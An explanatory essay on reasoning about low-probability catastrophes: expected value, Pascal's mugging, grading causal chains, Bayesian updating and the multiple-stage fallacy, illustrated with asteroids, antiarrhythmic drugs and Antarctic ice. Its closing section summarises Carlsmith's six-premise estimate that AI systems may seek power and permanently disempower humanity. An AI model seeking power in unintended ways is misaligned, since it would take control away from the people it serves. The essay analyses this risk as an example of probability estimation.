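# When a Plausible Mechanism Justifies Acting on a Tiny Probability of Catastrophe

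## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Risk analysts use the term "low-probability, high-stakes risks" for dangers that will almost certainly not occur in any given year but would kill millions or billions of people if they did. Here, the probability is roughly one in ten thousand or less over the period of the decision, and often far less. A government or laboratory facing such a danger usually has no past cases to count, but it may have a mechanism, which is a chain of causes, with each step stated, that leads from present conditions to the harm. Some philosophers, lawyers and scientists think a mechanism matters only insofar as it changes the probability. Others think a credible mechanism can justify precautions before anyone can estimate the probability.

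### Three cases

Few people find it absurd that governments spend money on the tiny risk of a large asteroid impact. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the annual probability of such an impact at about one in a billion, and observe that governments still spend large sums assessing the danger. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids passing near the Earth. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, more than NASA had requested, according to the Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

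A contrasting case is the thought experiment that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, from a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger again. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

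In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who forgot his gun promises Blaise Pascal an enormous number of extra happy days in return for his wallet, and Pascal hands it over. The name recalls Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet. Both muggings involve only finite quantities, so the well-known puzzles about infinity can't explain what has gone wrong.

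The remaining case is dropping a pencil, which Ord and colleagues raise as an objection to their own work. They argue that nobody should take a very low published estimate of risk at face value, because the argument behind it may contain a mistake. But nobody can completely disprove that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so their reasoning might seem to forbid everything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public debate, discusses the more general worry that, if tiny probabilities matter, people could justify prohibiting almost anything by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster.

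Of these cases, only the asteroid seems to justify spending money. The size of the harm can't be the reason, since the pencil would do at least as much damage and the mugger threatens vastly more.

### Expected value

The standard tool for comparing such cases is expected value. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek calculates an option's expected value by multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Under expected value theory, a decision-maker picks the option with the highest total.

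Take an asteroid that would kill a billion people, at one chance in a billion a year:

1,000,000,000 deaths × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1 expected death a year

One death a year is fewer than ladders cause, and on this calculation alone, spending $300 million a year on asteroids looks like poor value. The case for the spending has to include other considerations, such as the fact that smaller impacts are far more common. Ord and colleagues also note, in discussing the destruction of the Earth, that losing all future generations may be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

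Now the mugger. Bostrom's Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day. He puts the probability that the stranger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that the stranger has them and will also keep his promise at one in ten quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

1,000 quadrillion days × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 expected days

Pascal comes out 99 days ahead after subtracting the one day he gives up, and he admits he sees no flaw in the mathematics. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have raised the offer.

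A natural reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Yudkowsky's version addresses a precise form of this reply, based on a formal rule called Solomonoff induction. The rule gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra binary digit halves the probability. But a very short program can specify a very large number. Going from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 victims adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so the probability hardly falls while the number of victims grows enormously. Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that followed the rule exactly and had no instinct to dismiss the mugger. There are many other replies, and the best known is to ignore probabilities below some threshold.

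People dismiss the pencil for a different reason. Ord and colleagues point out that dropping a pencil has "no plausible mechanism for destroying the world", so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the expected losses cancel out. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the same might be true of the mugger, since perhaps paying him is as likely to kill people as refusing. Another replied that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance. That makes refusing very slightly more likely to kill people than paying, a difference the pencil case lacks, and multiplying even a slight difference by 3^^^^3 is enough to keep the expected losses from canceling out.

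### Where the probabilities come from

These sums take the probabilities as given, and the asteroid's and the mugger's have very different origins.

Some probabilities can be calculated from past records. An insurer, for example, can divide the number of houses that burned last year by the total number of houses. The base rate of an event is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past, and where a long record exists, it is hard to find a better estimate. Some philosophers have gone further and defined probability as the frequency in the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes problems with this view, several of which are most serious for catastrophes. A record of *n* cases can only produce fractions in steps of 1/*n*, so two hundred years of observation cannot, by counting alone, yield a figure like one in a million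 a year. An event that has never happened gets a frequency of zero, though hardly anyone would conclude that it can't happen. The frequency also changes with the choice of cases to count. A non-smoking man's chance of living to eighty depends on whether he is counted among men or among non-smokers, and it is far from obvious which class a new kind of disaster belongs to.

Other probabilities are judgements about how confident someone is, or ought to be, on the evidence available. One old way to measure such a judgement is by betting. A person believes in an event to degree *p* if *p* is the price they would consider fair for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. This method fails for the end of the world because the winner couldn't collect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain made such a bet, for a million pounds, that the world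 would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999. Consistency is a weak check as well, because a person's degrees of belief can obey every rule of the probability calculus and still be crazy.

Judgement is still necessary. *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch without any large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that risk managers routinely have to derive their probabilities from imprecise and contested expert opinion, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

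The asteroid estimate rests on both a record and a model. Craters are a record of past impacts, and astronomers can calculate a particular asteroid's chance of hitting Earth by putting its position, velocity and mass into a model of its orbit. Pascal's one in ten quadrillion rests only on judgement. If he had named a probability a thousand times smaller, his expected gain from the same offer would have dropped from 100 happy days to a tenth of a day, and he should have kept his wallet. He could not have observed anything in that alley that showed which figure was right.

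The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines three terms from decision theory. A choice involves *risk* when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, *uncertainty* when the outcomes are known but their probabilities are missing or imprecise, and *ignorance* when the list of outcomes is incomplete. (Most writing about catastrophes uses "risk" more loosely, for any danger.) Describing a new route to disaster reduces ignorance by adding an outcome to the list, but it doesn't supply a probability.

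### Possible, plausible and probable

Philosophers of science disagree about what a mechanism is. The broadest definition in common use, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), is a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation, so heat leaves less easily than it entered. A physicist can check each step separately. The definition deliberately omits any requirement that a mechanism work regularly. It therefore includes mechanisms that operate only once, which it must do to cover an unprecedented catastrophe.

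By this standard, the mugger's threat has a mechanism. Yudkowsky spells out the steps that would have to be true: our world is a simulation, it runs inside an environment that can perform computations of any size, and the mugger is in contact with an operator outside. Nothing that anyone knows supports these steps, whereas the asteroid's chain runs through gravity, orbits and the energy of a collision, all of which are familiar physics. Nobody has proposed a chain for the pencil. Since the asteroid and the mugger both have one, distinguishing between them has to involve the quality of the steps.

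It helps to distinguish three words that people often use interchangeably. A harm is *possible* if nobody can rule it out, which is a very low bar. It is *plausible* if each step of its mechanism is supported by established knowledge, or at least consistent with it. A harm can be more or less *probable*, and a number between 0 and 1 expresses how probable it is.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik, who defends a version of the precautionary principle, holds that a threat can be plausible without being even minimally probable. Scientific arguments must still support the hypothesis, and they can appeal to its coherence, explanatory power, simplicity, or analogy with something already understood. By analogy, a new fibre with the shape and durability of asbestos would be a plausible cause of lung disease before anyone had the data to estimate the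 probability.

There are two ways to make sense of this, though it can sound like a contradiction because a plausible threat seems to need some probability. A person may find a threat plausible but decline to give it a probability because the evidence doesn't support one. Or they may find every step sound but still think the whole threat almost impossible, because the steps would have to coincide. Kaczmarek's example of a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row fits this second reading. Thirty heads in a row has a probability of about one in a billion, the same as the figure for the asteroid, and nobody would have to revise their physics if it happened.

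A danger can also be probable when no one knows its mechanism. In the 1840s, one maternity clinic in Vienna had a much higher death rate than the clinic next to it, year after year, and no doctor could explain how the deaths came about.

### Two questions

When someone says that asteroids deserve money because scientists know how an impact would happen, the remark could mean two different things.

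The claim that a plausible mechanism justifies acting could be a claim about belief: a danger with a plausible mechanism is more likely than a danger without one, or at least deserves a higher estimate. The question is then whether a mechanism raises the probability, and by how much. If a mechanism matters only in this way, it has no further bearing on the decision once the probability has been estimated. Two dangers with the same probability and the same harm should get the same treatment, even if one has a more plausible mechanism.

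It could also be a claim about choice, that the mechanism matters to the decision even after we have accounted for it in the probability. If that is true, two dangers with the same probability and stakes may call for different responses.

The opening cases can't separate these claims, because the asteroid has both the better mechanism and the much higher probability, at one in a billion a year against one in ten quadrillion for Pascal's mugger. Kaczmarek's pair of cases does better. In *Mugger*, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell. In *Moonshot*, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and for the same pocket change she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would refuse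 the man and take the warlord's bet, and he reckons that many people feel the same. A few of those he spoke to thought it reasonable to refuse both, though even they found it stranger to be obliged to pay the mugger. Intuitions about the pair don't settle whether mechanisms matter beyond the number or whether people don't really accept the stipulation and give the magician a far lower probability than the story specifies.

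The answer affects how agencies rank dangers and, more directly, what they ban. An agency that uses mechanisms only to estimate probabilities will rank asteroids against epidemics by expected loss, and will have no reason to prioritise the danger it understands better. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem quotes a version of the precautionary principle that is triggered by a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to catastrophe, with no mention of probability. Such a rule could stop a few reckless projects or most of modern industry, depending on how much it takes for a mechanism to count as plausible.

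Scientists investigate dangers and are sometimes accused of creating them. Before the large particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN began work, critics and physicists discussed several ways in which a collision might destroy the Earth, including by creating a black hole that failed to evaporate. Ord and colleagues remark that, if such a fear was justified, not turning the machine on was a simple way to avoid the risk. That would also have meant giving up the physics experiments.

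## Writing out the causal story and grading each step

People can't test the worry that burning fossil fuels could flood the world's coasts until somebody spells out how the flooding would happen. Breaking that explanation into steps gives specialists separate claims to check. It can also reveal that someone who feels sure of the whole story is guessing about one step.

### From a worry to a chain

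The chain starts from conditions that already hold. Here, people burn large amounts of coal, oil and gas, and much of the West Antarctic ice sheet lies on rock below sea level. Each step after that states a cause and its effect. It helps to write beside each step what could stop it, and what an observer would see if it were happening. The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that warming could destroy this ice sheet, and a modern version of his chain might look like this:

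| Step | What could stop it | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide warms the polar regions more than the global average | Ocean currents that keep Antarctica cold | Polar temperatures rising faster than temperatures elsewhere |
| Warmer air or seawater thins the ice shelves, which float at the edge of the ice sheet | Enough new snow to replace the lost ice | Shelves getting thinner or breaking up |
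| With less shelf to hold them back, the glaciers behind speed up | Ridges on the sea floor that the ice still grips | Glaciers accelerating after a shelf thins |
| The glaciers retreat onto deeper rock, where thicker ice meets the sea and drains faster still | Rock that rises inland instead of deepening | Ice lifting off its bed further and further inland |
| The sea rises by several metres and floods the homes of hundreds of millions of people | Sea walls, or enough time to move | Tide gauges rising faster each decade |

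A step is small enough when a specialist would know how to test it. "The ice sheet collapses" is too big, but "warm water reaches the underside of the ice shelf" is about right, because an oceanographer can drill through the shelf and lower a thermometer.

Toxicologists write similar causal chains for chemicals, called adverse outcome pathways (AOPs). AOP-Wiki's *Developers' Handbook 2.8* recommends testing whether a step is essential by preventing or altering it and then examining all the later steps. If the later steps still happen, the harm has another route and the chain needs redrawing.

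### Grading the steps

Once the steps are separate, a reader can grade each one by the kind of evidence behind it. This scale runs from worst to best:

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known science | The step could happen only if a well-tested theory were false | A prayer said today shortens a hospital stay that ended years ago |
| Merely not excluded | Nothing rules the step out, and nothing supports it | Pascal's mugger is in contact with an operator outside our universe |
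| Supported by analogy | Something similar is known to have the same effect | A new fibre shaped like asbestos causes lung disease |
| Shown in a model or experiment | A laboratory test, an animal study or a calculation from tested theory produces the effect | A chemical causes tumours in mice |
| Observed in the world | Researchers have found this cause producing this effect in the setting that matters | Cigarette smoke causes lung cancer in people |

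The top three grades cover most of the kinds of evidence that *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) lists for mechanisms: analogy, simulation, confirmed theory, laboratory experiments and direct observation. Observation in the world ranks above experiment because, as Howick and Aronson warn, findings from tightly controlled laboratory conditions don't always apply outside them.

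The harm happens only if every step does, so the whole chain should get no better grade than its weakest step. Similarly, the probability that every step happens can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. If four steps are each 90% likely and a fifth has one chance in a million, the chain has at most one chance in a million, and probably less. A mugger who expertly explained how to simulate a universe would still have no evidence that he could contact anyone outside this one.

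A grade measures how well supported a step is, not how probable it is. Thirty heads in a row would get the top grade even though it almost never happens, and a step that nobody has studied might turn out to be common.

Two steps with the same grade can also differ in how settled they are, because one may depend on a single badly run experiment and the other on twenty good ones. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen et al., 2018) uses a seven-point scale that runs from "established" to "ruled out". A claim's rating depends on how confident the evidence makes people and how much that confidence could change with further research. The book also uses a version of the weakest-step rule, giving a causal claim the lower of two ratings, one for the mechanism and one for the correlation.

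### What a mechanism proves

That second rating reflects a long argument in the philosophy of medicine. In 2007, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need to show that the cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that might produce both, and that some mechanism links them and accounts for the correlation. Williamson stresses that researchers need to show only that a mechanism exists, not how it works in detail. The word "normally" allows for cases such as a blood clot caused by a failure to treat someone, where no physical process runs from the missing treatment to the clot.

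The argument for requiring a mechanism is that correlations have many possible explanations, including chance, biased measurement and some third factor. Williamson gives the example of mobile phones. The International Agency for Research on Cancer found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers in the largest study and in a large Swedish one. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, though it didn't rule out that phones cause cancer.

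Parkkinen and colleagues report that the same agency's working group also classified benzo[a]pyrene, a pollutant in tobacco smoke and industrial soot, as a human carcinogen without any epidemiological data on it. The group relied on animal experiments and evidence about the mechanism. This is closer to the position of someone assessing an unprecedented catastrophe, although toxicologists can at least test the chemical on animals.

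If Russo and Williamson are right, nobody can fully establish that something will cause a new kind of catastrophe, because there are no past cases in which to find a correlation. Often researchers can only find correlations for individual steps. But Williamson thinks it may still be appropriate to act on an unestablished causal claim as a precaution, when acting is easy or when failing to act would do serious harm.

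The statistician Austin Bradford Hill was more relaxed about mechanisms. His 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease* lists nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. Biological plausibility is one of them, but he was convinced that we "cannot demand" it, because it depends on what biologists know at the time. A nineteenth-century essayist, for example, mocked the idea that a ship's passenger might catch typhus from vermin on the bodies of the sick, but lice do spread typhus. Bradford Hill also described a nickel refinery in South Wales where sixteen workers died of lung cancer in ten years, compared with the one expected from national death rates. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but he doubted that anyone would hesitate to call the work a grave hazard.

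The unexplained deaths at the Vienna maternity clinic are another such case. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that antiseptic procedures reduced the deaths, but his colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Howick (2011) argues in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* that countless mothers and babies died because doctors waited for a mechanism.

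None of this helps Pascal's mugger. Bradford Hill was asking how to interpret an association people had already observed, and a strong enough record of observations can make up for an implausible mechanism. Without a record, the case depends much more on the mechanism.

Howick thinks mechanisms are less reliable than philosophers assume. One reason is that researchers rarely know all the relevant ones. He gives the example of a metabolism chart with 49 explanatory notes, including one about two reactions whose order is still unknown. Another reason is that mechanisms can behave unpredictably when people interfere with them. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat.

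He would trust reasoning from a mechanism only if researchers had identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to the outcome and knew how they respond to it, and if the reasoning allowed for the mechanisms' complexity and the role of chance. His example of success is radiotherapy for large goitres, swellings of the thyroid that can press on the windpipe. Doctors already knew that radiotherapy shrank goitres and was generally safe, and it takes little theory to see that a smaller obstruction makes breathing easier. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and breathing improved.

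The goitre chain is short and mostly mechanical. Howick's objections are most serious for long chains through complex systems such as bodies, and much less serious for an asteroid's orbit. Ice sheets, economies and epidemics are uncomfortably similar to bodies in this respect.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die if their hearts produce extra beats from the lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that doctors often treated these beats with antiarrhythmic drugs. The reasoning had two steps: the drugs suppress the extra beats, and having fewer of them lowers the risk of death.

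The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the second step. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Each patient first took a drug openly. Only patients whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main comparison, where researchers randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without patients or doctors knowing which. So the first step had already worked in everyone being compared.

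In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

Arrhythmia killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching individual patients would have had little warning. The researchers couldn't say why the drugs were killing people. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they continued with the third drug, moricizine, and changed the rules to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

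Howick calls this a failure of reasoning from mechanisms, and cites an estimate that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that nobody had examined the mechanism properly, and that there was little reason to think reducing arrhythmia would reduce deaths. They concede that this is clearer in retrospect. That weakens their defence, because it is easy to identify the missing evidence once a trial's results are known.

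The grading scale would have helped only a careful user. The second step required that removing the extra beats prevented deaths, which doctors hadn't observed. They had observed that extra beats and deaths went together, and a careless user might have graded the step "observed in the world" on that basis.

Precautions can fail in the same way. Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. According to Parkkinen and colleagues, later studies made clear that the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* explains that a baby lying face down may be unable to breathe against a pillow. The doctors had a plausible account of one danger but overlooked another, so a proposed precaution needs its own causal chain, graded as strictly as the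 chain for the harm.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

Mercer's warning proved more accurate. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, the philosopher Henry Shue (2015) quotes Mercer's 1978 prediction that the loss of West Antarctic ice would probably be "the first disastrous result of continued fossil fuel consumption". The prediction depended on warming being stronger at high latitudes, which Mercer thought likely. He said the sign to look for was the breakup of the Antarctic Peninsula's ice shelves, starting in the north and spreading south. The Larsen A shelf broke up in 1995, and Larsen B, its neighbour to the south, followed in 2002.

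For a long time most experts expected the main ice sheet to hold. Shue notes that in 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not consider a collapse likely in the twenty-first century. He then describes two papers from 2014. In one, Eric Rignot and colleagues reported that the grounding lines of four glaciers, where the ice lifts off its bed and begins to float, had retreated rapidly between 1992 and 2011. In the other, Ian Joughin and colleagues argued that a collapse might already have begun at one of the four, Thwaites Glacier. One of the papers suggested that the ice had thinned and come off a ridge on the sea floor several decades earlier, which would mean that one of the barriers in the chain had failed before anyone was monitoring it.

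Shue would require action against massive losses if the mechanism is well understood, its conditions are accumulating and prevention isn't too expensive. He concludes that the collapse is now irretrievable and will probably take two or three centuries, which is firmer than the evidence he cites. The title of Joughin's paper says only that collapse is "potentially under way", and Shue mentions in his footnotes a conflict between climate models and the record of past climates.

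Glaciologists were still arguing about the mechanism in 2025. In some computer models, the present retreat isn't yet self-sustaining but could become so if the ocean stays as warm as it is now. In others, today's ocean temperatures are enough to destroy the main glaciers over several centuries. The most alarming projections for this century also included a further step, in which losing the ice shelves exposes cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight, one after another. Nobody has seen this happen on the scale those projections assume, and more recent simulations of Thwaites suggest it is unlikely there before 2100.

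The slow and fast versions of the causal chain deserve different grades. Researchers have observed most of the physical steps in the slow version and disagree mainly about whether the retreat will continue by itself. The fast version also requires the cliffs to fail, so its grade can't be higher than the grade for that step. Mercer was partly wrong about the details. He expected warmer summers to melt the shelves from above, whereas the glaciers that now cause most concern are losing ice to warm seawater underneath. This error doesn't break his chain, because the heat still reaches the ice.

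These two cases can't show how often plausible mechanisms turn out to be right, because both are well known for how they ended. In medicine the record isn't encouraging. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* quotes the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who says there are "countless examples" of treatments that made scientific sense, and sometimes worked in animals, but did nothing for people.

### Signs of a bad chain

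Some weaknesses are visible before anyone looks up the evidence, and a common one is a step stated only in general terms. "The economy fails and society breaks down" leaves out which supplies run out, how quickly, and why nobody restores them, so no specialist can test it. Parkkinen and colleagues use the term "just-so stories" for descriptions of mechanisms with no good research behind them. Asking for quantities is a useful check. Mercer's chain is much easier to assess once someone asks how much ice would be lost and by what date, because the answers distinguish the slow version from the fast one.

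It is also a bad sign if no possible observation would count against the chain. Pascal's mugger can explain away anything that happens in the alley, because nobody can inspect the source of his powers. Mercer named the ice shelves, so people would have had good reason to doubt him if the shelves had stayed intact through decades of strong warming.

The easiest fault to miss is leaving out whatever would work against the harm. Parkkinen and colleagues advise anyone assessing a mechanism to look for others that counteract it, and to ask what evidence there is that these are weaker. For a catastrophe, the counteracting mechanisms include how people respond. If the sea rose by several metres over three centuries, whole cities would have to move, at enormous cost, but a causal story that ends with their inhabitants drowning needs another step to explain why they stayed.

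## Turning a causal chain into a probability

Carefully grading each step in a causal chain doesn't produce a probability, and anyone choosing between sea walls and vaccines will want one. People commonly estimate it in one of two ways. They can start with how rare such hazards are and decide how much a good causal story should change that figure, or they can assign a probability to every step and multiply.

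### How much a good story is worth

Suppose a committee reviews proposed hazards, of which only one in a million is real. A convincing mechanism should make the committee more worried about a proposal if real hazards come with convincing mechanisms more often than false ones do.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of one in a million is the same as odds of 1 to 999,999. The rule is:

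posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hazard is real before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hazard is real than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Suppose every real hazard has a plausible mechanism, and so does one false hazard in twenty. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, so finding a plausible mechanism raises a probability of one in a million to about one in 50,000.

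Counting gives the same answer. Among a million proposed hazards, one is real and has a good story. About 50,000 of the false ones also have good stories, and the committee can't tell the real hazard from these by the story alone.

The result depends heavily on how often false hazards get good stories:

| Share of false hazards with a good story | Likelihood ratio | Probability after hearing the story |
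|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

There is no good measurement of how often false claims about catastrophes come with a plausible mechanism. In medicine the share is probably high, because so many treatments that sounded sensible did nothing. Effort also raises the share, since someone who keeps rewriting a story until nobody can fault it will end up with a good story about almost anything. Pascal's mugger can invent a mechanism in seconds whether or not he has magic powers, so hearing it should hardly change anyone's mind.

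The committee can get a higher ratio by setting a stricter test, such as accepting only causal chains in which researchers have observed every step. Few false hazards will pass, but some real ones will fail, as the one behind the deaths at the Vienna maternity clinic would have in the 1840s. Suppose four in five real hazards pass the test, and one in twenty false ones. Passing then multiplies the odds that a hazard is real by 16. Failing divides them by about five, which justifies less worry but doesn't rule the hazard out.

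All this assumes that the starting figure of one in a million is right. If it should have been one in a billion, the same causal story raises the probability of the hazard to one in 50 million.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

The other method looks inside the story. For a harm that needs steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

"P(B given A)" is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of B in a world where A has already happened. Chains shrink quickly under this rule. With six steps, all equally likely:

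| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% |

Small errors in the steps also multiply. If the true probability of each of six steps is twice the analyst's estimate, the estimate for the whole chain is too low by a factor of 64.

The most important word in the formula is "given". Suppose each of six steps looks 50% likely today, but once one step has happened the next becomes 90% likely. The chain then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 30%, instead of the 1.6% it would have if the steps were independent. Dependence can also lower the total. If the first step frightens people into taking precautions, and each later step falls to 30%, the total is about 0.1%. The highest of these three answers is more than two hundred times the lowest, but an analyst who asked only how likely each step looks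 today would answer 1.6% in every case.

A harm may also come about by several routes. If no two routes can happen together, their probabilities add. Otherwise the analyst must subtract the overlap, so two independent routes at 50% each make the harm 75% likely rather than 100%. Leaving out a route makes the total too low, and an analyst can never be sure of having listed them all.

The chain and the likelihood ratio are alternative ways of using the same evidence. Someone who has already multiplied the probabilities of the steps shouldn't then multiply the result by 20 because the mechanism is plausible.

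### The dispute over long chains

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's figures, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%.

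Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* uses this as its main example of a mistake he thinks is common, in which someone breaks an event into stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number that looks rigorous. One problem is that people estimate each stage's probability from how things look today, instead of assuming the earlier stages have already happened. A Trump who had won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, and people struggle to imagine in advance how far four surprises would change their opinion. People also forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage. And they tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can push almost anything towards zero by adding more stages. The market's 74% implied something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky points out that those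 numbers would have sounded very overconfident without a market to support them. He advised avoiding the method altogether.

He also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman had considered about 30 things that might go wrong. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that each of his numbers already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none likely enough to matter. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He conceded that it is really hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His early version also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they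 gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman still thinks the method is good in general. Businesses use it to predict sales by estimating what share of visitors will reach each stage of a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. That is a fair point about sales, but someone estimating the probability of a new kind of catastrophe lacks the data on each stage and the quick feedback on errors that a shop has.

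The Trump case is weaker evidence than it looks, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article making the same argument as Yudkowsky, grants that Silver may not have been wrong to give Trump a low chance in advance. The stronger criticism is of what his numbers implied about Trump's chances once he had already won four stages.

If a harm requires six things to happen, someone who guesses its probability directly is still making a judgement about all six, just without writing it down. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, Van Gelder (2016) discusses the claim that people make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply even when the steps are independent. He suggests Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why. That would make sense if most of the chains people meet in ordinary life have dependent steps. People also tend to find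 detailed stories more believable than they should, which is another reason to do the multiplication.

Listing routes to an event can mislead in the same way as listing stages. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone could make an event look likely by thinking of many ways it might happen. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, there is about a 40% chance that at least one happens. But that figure means very little if the person chose 5% only because it felt rude to say 0.01%.

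### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to artificial intelligence, breaking one version of the worry into six premises. Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In 2023, superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, estimated probabilities for the same premises, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

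| Premise, each assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
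| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | About 5% | About 0.2% |

Both sets of figures are now historical, and 5% is far from tiny. The figures are useful here because Carlsmith explained each number and tested how far he could trust the total.

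Carlsmith had limited confidence in his estimate. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that his lowest and highest plausible numbers gave a range from about 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. In late 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's future, though that figure covers more than the six premises and has no 2070 deadline.

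Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers for the six premises gives 0.2%, which understates the group's opinion by a factor of five, since their overall estimate for all six together was 1%. The gap could come partly from the bias Yudkowsky describes and partly from the arithmetic, because the product of a group's median answers needn't equal the median of the members' own products.

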